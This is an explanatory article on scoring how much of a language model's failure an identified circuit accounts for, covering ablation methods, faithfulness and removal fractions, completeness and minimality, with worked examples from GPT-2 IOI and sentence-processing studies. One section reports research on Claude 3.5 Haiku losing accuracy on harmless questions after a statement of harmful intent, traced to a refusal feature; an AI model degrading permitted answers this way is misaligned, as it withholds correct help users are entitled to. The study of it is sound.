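# Measuring how much of an AI model's failure an identified circuit explains

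## What it means for a circuit to account for a failure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Researchers often study one behaviour at a time, such as how a language model completes a certain kind of sentence, and look for a small set of internal components, called a circuit, that produces it. The behaviour can also be a mistake. When a model gives a wrong or harmful answer, a researcher may trace the answer to a circuit and offer the circuit as the explanation. There are several scores for how much of the mistake a circuit explains. They measure different things, so a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

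To account for a failure, a circuit has to get the answer wrong in the same way the model does. Most circuits in the literature explain successes, because researchers usually pick tasks that the model performs reliably. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an account of how a model succeeds at a task does not necessarily explain why it fails. A circuit that gives the right answer where the full model gives a wrong one may capture real task computation, but it leaves out what caused the error.

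### The model as a graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The models here are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Later circuit work builds on the description of this arrangement in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is just the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far.

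After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit would not change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore mostly work with the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

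In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit difference most among the common measures. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each one shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whereas the same contribution can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component that raises both candidates' logits equally also leaves the difference unchanged, which is useful for studying why the model chose one name over another rather than why it chose a name at all.

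Much of the evidence on circuits comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must choose between two names. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is Mary, the indirect object, and the likely error is John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Over 100,000 such prompts, the full model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time and failed on the remaining 0.7%. Its logit difference in favour of the right name averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

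Because all components add their outputs to a shared sum, a component's output can reach any later component directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, in which each node is a component and each edge runs from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses heads and MLP layers as nodes, plus nodes for the input tokens and the output logits. Other researchers use smaller components, down to single neurons inside an MLP layer, which makes the graph much larger. The five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

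A circuit is a subset of this graph, given as either nodes or edges, that is claimed to produce a behaviour. Its complement is everything else in the model. A circuit defined by nodes includes or excludes each attention head as a whole, whereas one defined by edges can include a head's connection to one component and leave its connection to another in the complement. Researchers may also leave part of the complement intact. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, so their "circuit of 26 heads" operates with every MLP layer in place, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

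### Switching parts off

Testing a circuit requires switching off parts of the model. They can't simply be deleted, because each component needs an input along each of its incoming edges. As Shi and colleagues explain, something must be supplied in place of a removed edge. Ablation replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) with a value that carries no information about the case being tested. There are four usual choices for this value.

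Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual output as a constant offset.

Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated.

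Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) stress in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both resample and mean ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a learned constant, the one that keeps the ablated model's output closest, on average, to the full model's. Li and Janson chose this constant because a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, which is the effect one wants to measure, and it can also "spoof" later components by feeding them misleading information. For example, an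 activation borrowed from the sentence about Charlie may signal to later heads that no name was repeated, and some of the resulting damage comes from that false signal rather than from the loss of the true one. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage than the optimal constant. On IOI, for the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did, which indicates how much the choice of value can change a score.

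Activation patching is the more general technique of copying activations from one run of the model into another. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. Choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key respect. For IOI, the corrupted prompt could end in "Mary gave a drink to", which makes John the right answer.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
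3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the saved one. All later components then compute from the altered stream.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched clean run.

If the difference collapses, the behaviour needed the component's clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation. Denoising instead copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. In either direction, patching detects only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, it misses a head that only registers that a name should come next, because that head behaves the same on both prompts.

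The vocabulary becomes awkward when the behaviour under study is a failure. A "clean" prompt is one that elicits the behaviour, so here it is the prompt the model gets wrong, and the "corrupted" prompt is a similar one it gets right. The logit difference is also reversed, so it is the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's.

### Three questions about a failure

Suppose GPT-2 small completes the sentence with John, and a researcher proposes a circuit for the mistake.

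To test whether the circuit alone produces the failure, the researcher ablates the complement and checks whether the output is still John. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it matches the whole model when run on its own. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026), which studies how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects, instead swaps the circuit's activations between paired sentences and measures how far the prediction shifts with them. The paper's reason is that the complement is hard to define, especially for a single component. The two tests are not interchangeable. Miller and colleagues note that when a researcher puts clean activations into a corrupted run, their signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit, whereas ablating the complement confines it to the circuit.

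To test whether the failure depends on the circuit, the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. The removal effect is the share of the behaviour that disappears. Any large ablation reduces the model's capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani subtract the drop in accuracy caused by ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up. This precaution is sensible because, for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, they found that ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit.

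Failures need even more care here, because many kinds of change can remove a wrong answer. A model damaged enough to choose at random no longer prefers John, and its logit difference moves towards zero, as it would after a real repair. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking the individual logits. If John's logit has fallen and Mary's has not risen, the ablation may only have damaged the model.

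A circuit usually comes with an account of the algorithm it implements, which can be tested by checking whether it predicts the model's behavior under new interventions. For indirect object identification (IOI), the algorithm Wang and colleagues describe has three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. If certain heads carry the identity of the repeated name, then copying their activations from a sentence that repeats Mary into one that repeats John should make the model answer John, because the algorithm gives John after the same swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. An algorithm proposed for a failure would be a faulty rule, perhaps "repeat the most recent name", and it would also have to predict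 the model's answers after the swaps, including the wrong ones.

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how sufficiency and necessity differ, and the same reasoning applies to mistakes. If two separate routes each push the model to say John, either route alone produces the failure, so ablating one does not remove it. If the failure needs two parts acting together, ablating either part removes it, but neither part produces it alone. A circuit could also pass both tests while the account of what it computes is wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore distinguishes the scientific claim that certain components support a behaviour from the claim that a simpler object, such as an algorithm, matches the network under corresponding interventions, although the statistics for the two are similar.

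### One output, a class of outputs, a rate

It also matters whether the circuit is supposed to explain a kind of failure or a particular one. Theorists of causation distinguish general causes, which tend to bring about a kind of event, from actual causes, which brought about a particular event. *What caused what?* (2017) gives an example from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, where general causation concerns whether a large framework of enemy territory typically causes the program to invade, and actual causation concerns what caused the invasion in a given game. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) argues that explanation calls for actual causes, meaning facts without which the observed outcome would not have occurred.

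Most circuit research deals with the general kind. A score is an average over a set of prompts and interventions, and Asiaee recommends stating both because changing either one changes the claim. Circuits also come from averages. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the standard procedure, which scores every edge on each example, averages each edge's scores across examples, and keeps the top-ranked edges. This produces a single circuit even if the model handles some examples differently.

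They found a single circuit for a mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found for the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently does the two tasks differently. A circuit's high score on a class of outputs is therefore no evidence that one mechanism produces them all.

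Even a single task can involve several circuits. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter within tasks and compared circuits across 136 pairs of variants. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant's prompts in only 43 pairs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and found that GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on the order of the names.

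Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each example of a task and measured how much of it belonged to the task's common circuit, meaning the components present in at least half of the examples. For heads and MLP layers, the median share was 88.6% or 78.4%, depending on the method. For neurons, it was about 4%. The model probably uses the same heads and layers for most examples of a task, but not in quite the same way. These results only cover tasks the model can do. Mistakes may well be more varied, since a model can miss the right answer for many reasons. Anyone who explains one bad output with a circuit averaged over hundreds of similar prompts should at least rerun the tests on that output.

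The rate of bad outputs is another target a circuit might explain. Zhang and colleagues define a model's error set as the prompts it gets wrong, and its error rate as the probability that a prompt falls in that set. GPT-2 small is 99.3% accurate on IOI prompts, so it gets about 700 of 100,000 wrong. A circuit that failed on a different 700 would match the rate without reproducing any of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted circuits to match the model's overall error rate, the circuits did not consistently recover its particular wrong answers. The rate also depends on which prompts people send. If hard prompts become twice as common, the rate can double with no change inside the model, so no circuit will explain the increase.

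## How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers on its own

A faithfulness score is based on a measure of the behaviour, m. For a failure, m could be the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, averaged over prompts the model gets wrong. Researchers measure m in the intact model, m(model), and again with the complement ablated, m(circuit). The difference between the two is hard to judge by itself, because a difference of 0.5 is small when m(model) is 4 and large when it is 0.6. Dividing m(circuit) by m(model) puts different tasks on a common scale, but an empty circuit can still get a nonzero score, since a model with every component ablated still produces an output, which may favour one of the answers.

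The remedy is to measure m once more with everything ablated, m(empty), and to count only the movement away from that value:

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The fraction recovered is how far the circuit alone moves m, divided by how far the whole model moves it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for its Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the same fraction with resample ablation, so its empty circuit is the model run on the corrupted prompt. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing a proposed algorithm, uses a similar fraction with the model's loss in place of m.

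The removal effect is the mirror image. It compares the whole model with the model minus the circuit:

N = (m(model) − m(circuit removed)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Removing the circuit leaves only the complement running, so N is 1 minus the complement's F. Papers often report the share of the behaviour that survives removal instead of the share that disappears, and they use conflicting names for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the surviving share "completeness", so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines completeness as the distance between the full model and the model without the circuit, so higher values are better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "necessity" for the accuracy that remains after removal, so a necessary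 circuit has a low necessity score.

For a failure, the values of F and N have these meanings:

| Value | F (circuit alone) | N (circuit removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | The circuit pushes towards the wrong answer less than the empty model does | Removing the circuit makes the failure stronger |
| 0 | The circuit adds nothing to the empty model | Removing the circuit changes nothing |
| 1 | The failure is as strong as in the whole model | The failure drops to the empty model's level |
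| Above 1 | The failure is stronger than in the whole model | The failure drops below the empty model's level |

This assumes that m(model) is well above m(empty). If the two are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial change in the circuit can produce an enormous score.

### An invented failure

The numbers in this example are invented. On a set of prompts that a model gets wrong, the wrong answer's logit is on average 4.0 above the right answer's. With everything ablated the difference is −1.0, so the empty model leans slightly towards the right answer. The proposed circuit alone gives 2.5, and the model without the circuit gives 1.5. Then:

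F = (2.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.70

N = (4.0 − 1.5) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.50

An F of 0.70 supports the claim that, on these prompts and with this ablation, the circuit alone produces 70% of the model's shift towards the wrong answer, leaving a residual of 30%. An F of 0.70 does not mean that the circuit accounts for 70% of the wrong answers. A logit difference of 2.5 gives odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, so the circuit alone could well get nearly all of these prompts wrong.

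An N of 0.50 supports the claim that half of the shift depends on the circuit. Disabling the circuit might still prevent hardly any of the failures, because the remaining difference of 1.5 favours the wrong answer by about 4.5 to 1.

The two scores differ because some of the push towards the wrong answer is redundant. The circuit alone moves m by 3.5 and the complement alone moves it by 2.5, which adds up to 6.0, but the whole model moves m by only 5.0. If the circuit and its complement depended on each other instead, their separate movements would add up to less than 5.0, and N would be larger than F. Leaving out the baseline hides the difference in this example, because the plain ratios for recovery and removal are both 62.5%.

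Real circuits can show the same gap. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which only eight neurons per MLP layer are active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability when the researchers set all the other neurons to zero. When they set those 11 to zero instead, 20% remained. The circuit is therefore almost enough to produce the prediction, but the model can partly produce it without the circuit. Both percentages are plain ratios to the original probability, with no empty baseline. The gap can also nearly disappear. For the task of matching a verb to its subject, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, score almost perfectly on both recovery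 and removal.

### Published scores from 0.07 to 3.48

The best-known faithfulness figure is for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, away from the full model's 3.56, and concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The 87% is the ratio of about 3.10 to 3.56, with no empty-circuit baseline subtracted.

The missing baseline probably matters little here. The three-name sentences behind the ablation values contain no hint about whether to choose John or Mary, so m(empty) should be near zero. Hanna and colleagues note that replacing the second "John" with a third name leaves the two original names about equally likely. The baseline would matter if the replacement activations came from sentences in which John is the right answer. Then m(empty) would be around −3.56, and a circuit with the same logit difference of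 3.10 would have an F of 0.94, because the same gap of 0.46 would be measured against a range twice as large.

The 87% figure also doesn't distinguish this circuit from a simpler one that Wang and colleagues built. The simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that make the right name less likely, and it was about as faithful.

Hanna and Mueller (2024) report much stranger scores in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, which studies ambiguous sentences that can lead a reader to the wrong interpretation. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" starts a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop or continue with "was". The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one continuation to the other,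 and looked for the features responsible. They took these features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

In Pythia-70m, a very small open model, the circuit for the politician sentences had 65 features and scored 3.48. The circuit for the guitarist sentences had 155 features and scored 0.20. In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, the scores were 0.23 and 0.07. These scores somewhat overstate how much of the behaviour the circuits recover on their own, because Hanna and Mueller left all features in the earliest layers switched on, including those outside the circuit.

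The score of 0.07 means that those 179 features recover 7% of the model's preference. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference is about three and a half times the whole model's, relative to the empty baseline. Hanna and Mueller think this circuit lacks many of the features that push the preference the other way. As they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand. They also averaged the ratio over individual sentences, and a few sentences with tiny denominators can distort such an average.

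The features they found still affected the model's behaviour. When they switched on features that detect subjects, switched off those that detect objects, and altered those that mark the ends of clauses, Pythia-70m reversed its usual preference on the politician sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. A circuit that scores far from 1 can therefore contain real causes of the behaviour, but it can't be called the whole mechanism.

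### Producing the behaviour or matching the model

Scores above 1 are possible because a model can contain components that reduce the behaviour being measured. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the right name's logit on IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. A circuit without them can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Whether this makes the circuit better depends on its purpose, since an explanation of what produces the behaviour may omit these heads, but an explanation of what the model computes has to include them.

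When researchers select a circuit's edges, they must choose whether to keep those with a negative effect. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute size of their effect, which keeps the strongly negative ones. They note that ranking by signed effect would give a better-performing circuit but discard the negative edges. On a task where GPT-2 small names the category a word belongs to, one automated method reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, while circuits chosen by ablating each edge directly did not. They still suspected that the successful circuit might have reached full faithfulness by missing important heads with a negative effect.

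Mueller and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" has been covering both goals, and they score them separately. They have each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to 100%, compute F for each circuit, and plot F against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where F equals 1:

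CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

Here k is the proportion of edges in the circuit, from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Suppose two methods produce circuits of the same size, with F values of 0.8 and 1.2. The second scores better on CPR, but both get the same CMD penalty because each F is 0.2 away from 1.

CMD is usually better suited to studying failures. If m is the wrong answer's advantage, a circuit with an F of 1.4 contains the parts that raise m but omits some of the parts that lower it. The model may fail because the parts that lower m are too weak, and a circuit without them could not show this. Mueller and colleagues also suggest CMD for explaining a model's full algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

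In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the best all-round method was a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect without ablating the edges one at a time. It had a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small. On the harder science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, the lowest CMD for any method with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. Ablating every edge separately measures each edge's effect exactly, but it was not reliably better. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. One reason may be that the effects of single edges do not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. Mueller and colleagues also had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow.

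These areas need careful interpretation because most of the horizontal axis covers large circuits. A method that recovered nothing until its circuit was the entire model would have a CMD of about 0.75 on this grid, which is what random circuits get in GPT-2 small. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges occupy only a fiftieth of the axis, so a method could recover nothing with 2% of the edges, match the model perfectly from 5% upwards, and still have a CMD of about 0.03. CPR and CMD are meant for comparing methods. Judging a single circuit proposed to explain a failure requires its own F and its size.

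### Choosing what to measure

All these scores depend on m, and Mueller and colleagues concede that no choice of m is perfect. The invented failure shows how much can turn on it. Suppose that all the failing prompts behave alike and that only the two answers receive any probability. The same four runs then give very different scores:

| Measured quantity | F | N |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.70 | 0.50 |
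| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| KL divergence from the model's output | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Share of prompts answered wrongly | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The softmax function causes most of the disagreement. Logit differences of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5 correspond to wrong-answer probabilities of 98%, 92% and 82%, which are much closer together. Counting wrong answers discards even more information, because it records only which answer is ahead. The wrong answer is ahead in all three cases, so by this count the circuit fully reproduces the failure, yet the failure does not depend on the circuit at all.

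Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also favour logit difference, partly because probability can miss components with a negative effect. When they corrupted IOI prompts by swapping names, logit difference detected both heads that oppose the right name, but probability detected only one, since a probability already close to zero has little room to fall. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) similarly argues that the fractional change in logit difference reflects a patch's success better than accuracy, measured as the share of predictions that flip.

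Logit difference compares only two answers. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, GPT-2 small nearly always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. Much of the rest goes to other words. A circuit could therefore match the model's logit difference exactly and still predict "the" instead of a name. Similarly, when the model gives a wrong answer, a circuit could match the logit difference without reproducing that answer.

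Some tasks have many acceptable answers. For example, any number from 42 to 99 is a valid ending to "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". Hanna and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the same measure for such tasks. It also reports probability difference where raw logits could be misleading, for instance when neighbouring tokens take much of the probability. Probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare.

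Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full output distributions of the model and the circuit. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the circuit's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the model's probabilities. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Dividing by the empty model's divergence gives the shares in the table. KL divergence works for any task and doesn't require a rival answer to be named. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* both use it to measure faithfulness. It suits the goal of matching the model because it penalises a circuit for overshooting as well as for falling short. However, it does not show the direction of the difference. A circuit can score poorly because it distributes probability differently among words unrelated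 to the mistake, and the score alone does not reveal this.

The measures also give different results in real models. Wang and colleagues made IOI harder by adding a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". The average logit difference fell by 65%, from 3.55 to 1.23, while the right name's probability fell by only about a quarter, from 0.49 to 0.36. The share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.7% to 23.4%. Someone investigating those errors would do well to report both the logit difference, which captures partial contributions, and the error rate, which users notice.

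### A failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a large repair of a real failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

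The failure comes from how certain attention heads distribute their attention. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and attends most where the two match best. On an ordinary question, a feature marking the correct answer produces a key that matches well, and the head carries that answer forward. With the harmful statement, this feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented the correct answer. But the heads no longer attended to it reliably. A refusal feature in the query interacted with harm-detection features in the keys and lowered the attention scores. In one such head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

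The researchers then suppressed the refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. As a share of what the harmful statement had cost:

(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) = 44.9 / 51.9 ≈ 87%

The number of questions answered wrongly fell from about 67 to about 9. Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same result, which is good evidence that the failure depends on those heads.

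This 87% measures something different from the 87% for the IOI circuit. The IOI figure is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduced with all the other heads ablated, while the Haiku figure is the share of the failure that intervening on the feature repaired. The Haiku figure resembles N, but the other end of its scale is the model's normal accuracy rather than an empty model's. The researchers also pushed the feature in the negative direction instead of replacing it with a neutral value, so the intervention may have done more than remove the feature's usual contribution.

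A failure can depend on a component that could never produce it alone, so the share of the failure repaired by suppressing a component does not show how much that component can reproduce. The refusal feature needs harm-detection features to interact with and attention heads to act through. To measure how much of the failure the proposed circuit reproduces, one would run all of these parts with the rest of the model ablated and check whether accuracy falls to about 48%, preferably on the same questions. A weaker test would be to switch on the refusal feature without the harmful statement. The 93% accuracy after suppression does not predict the result of either test.

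A repair can work without removing the cause. In another experiment, the researchers left the refusal feature alone and strengthened the harm-detection feature on the incorrect option, so that the heads attended to that option less. Accuracy rose to 81%, recovering about 63% of the lost accuracy. Anthropic describes this as hijacking the mechanism. The shares repaired by the two interventions add up to about 150% of the failure, so they can't be read as shares of the cause.

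Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option, the more obvious counterpart, did not consistently help. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over many layers or several features. It also found that parts of the activations that its features do not capture interact with the refusal feature in ways it has not worked out. The 9 or so questions that stayed wrong may or may not be the same 7% on which the correct-answer feature was more active on the wrong option.

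## What the circuit leaves out and what it need not contain

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still contain only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical, separate routes, either of which is enough to perform the task. A researcher who finds one route and ablates everything else gets the same logit difference as before, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Yet disabling only that route would not remove the behaviour, as with the two routes to John described earlier.

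### Completeness

A circuit is complete if it contains every component that the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, Wang and colleagues knock out the same components in the circuit and in the whole model, then compare the results. For a circuit C, a model M and any subset K of the circuit:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F here is the average logit difference, not the fraction recovered. A complete circuit has a low score for every K. In the example with two routes, let both C and K be the route the researcher found. The circuit without K is empty, so its logit difference is about zero. The model without K still has the other route and behaves as before, so the score is as large as the original logit difference.

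Nobody can check every subset K, because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a set of prompts. Researchers therefore test a sample of subsets. A high score on any of them proves that the circuit is incomplete, but even if all the scores are low, an untested subset could still have a high one.

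### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit has three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for most of the loss. They selected the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the knockout, called them backup name mover heads, and added them to the circuit. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and one mostly copies the wrong name. The heads that normally lower the right name's logit also lowered it less after the knockout, and one of them began to raise it.

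Wang and colleagues then chose subsets K in three ways. Ten subsets were random, and others were whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Both kinds gave low incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The remaining subsets came from a greedy search. At each step, the search draws ten heads at random from those still in the circuit and adds to K the one with the largest effect.

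The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) So after some knockouts, the circuit is almost useless for predicting what the model will do. The sets it found were hard to interpret because they mixed heads with different functions. One contained two name movers, two induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, and a head that attends to the previous token. The search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so the worst gap may be larger than 3.09.

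The full circuit does not score better on faithfulness than the simpler version without backup or negative heads. Random and class-wise knockouts do favor the full circuit, because the model performed much better than the simpler circuit after these knockouts. However, the greedy search found similarly large gaps between the model and each circuit, so adding the backup heads made the circuit more complete but still left it incomplete.

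### Minimality

The whole model is always a complete circuit, so completeness needs a counterweight. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing that the behaviour does not need. Knocking out one component at a time is a poor test of this, because a backup head looks useless while the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues therefore allow other components to be absent. For each component v, they look for a subset K of the rest of the circuit that makes this score high:

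minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

In the example with two routes, the circuit containing both is minimal because, once one route is removed, removing any part of the other destroys the behaviour.

The scores for the IOI circuit vary widely. With two related heads already knocked out, knocking out one of the heads that detect repeated names lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to about 37% of the model's 3.56. Two of the backup heads scored only about 1%, even with a favourable choice of which heads to knock out first. That drop, from 0.45 to 0.41, appeared only after the name movers and negative heads had been knocked out.

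Wang and colleagues conclude that every head has a nontrivial effect, though some effects are small. The test is lenient because it requires only one K per component and sets no threshold for a high score. The score is also an absolute value, so it does not show whether a component helps. With the first two name movers already knocked out, knocking out the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which gives the third the same score as an equal fall would.

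### Circuits that improve when parts are removed

The formulas do not always match the ideas behind them. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post Niels and Iván wrote during a research training programme in winter 2023–24, gives several counterexamples.

A circuit can leave out backup nodes. For example, node A might do one part of a task, while either B₁ or B₂ can do the other. Normally B₁ inhibits B₂, but if B₁ is ablated, B₂ takes over. The circuit {A, B₁} is faithful and minimal, and it contains every node that performs the task in the intact model, but it is incomplete because knocking out B₁ damages the circuit and not the model. Niels and Iván think one can argue either way about whether a circuit should have to include its backups. When the circuit is meant to explain a failure, whether to include B₂ depends on the purpose. B₂ did not help produce the wrong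 answer, but anyone who plans to prevent the next one by disabling B₁ needs to know about B₂.

Their other main example has nodes that cancel. Node A performs the task perfectly by itself. Two more nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs together. With both constants present, or neither, the answer is right. With only one of them, it is completely wrong. They assume zero ablation, which gives these results:

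| Circuit | Performance | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, and removing +1 makes it complete, even though incompleteness ought to mean that something is missing. This happens because K can be the empty set, in which case the incompleteness score is just the difference in performance between the circuit and the model. Any unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete, including one that is unfaithful because it contains too much.

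The whole model also passes as minimal, even though two of its three nodes are useless. Removing either constant alone ruins the answer, and the minimality score doesn't cover removing both. If the two constants are treated as one node, the whole model is no longer minimal, because removing that node changes nothing. Describing a model in finer detail can therefore make a circuit with useless parts count as minimal. Niels and Iván suggest scoring every subset of nodes instead of every node, but that again requires checking millions of subsets.

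The example depends partly on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace a constant with itself, so knocking out the +1 node would have no effect. Niels and Iván note that the problem also arises when the nodes are not perfectly constant. Real models do contain components that partly cancel each other. Knocking the two negative heads out of the IOI circuit raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, well above the whole model's.

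### Shares that add up to 0% or 200%

Redundancy also affects how much of a failure each part seems to explain. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyses three ways two routes can feed into a later component. In an AND gate, the component affects the output only if both routes are intact. In an OR gate, either route is enough. In an ADDER gate, each route contributes its own amount.

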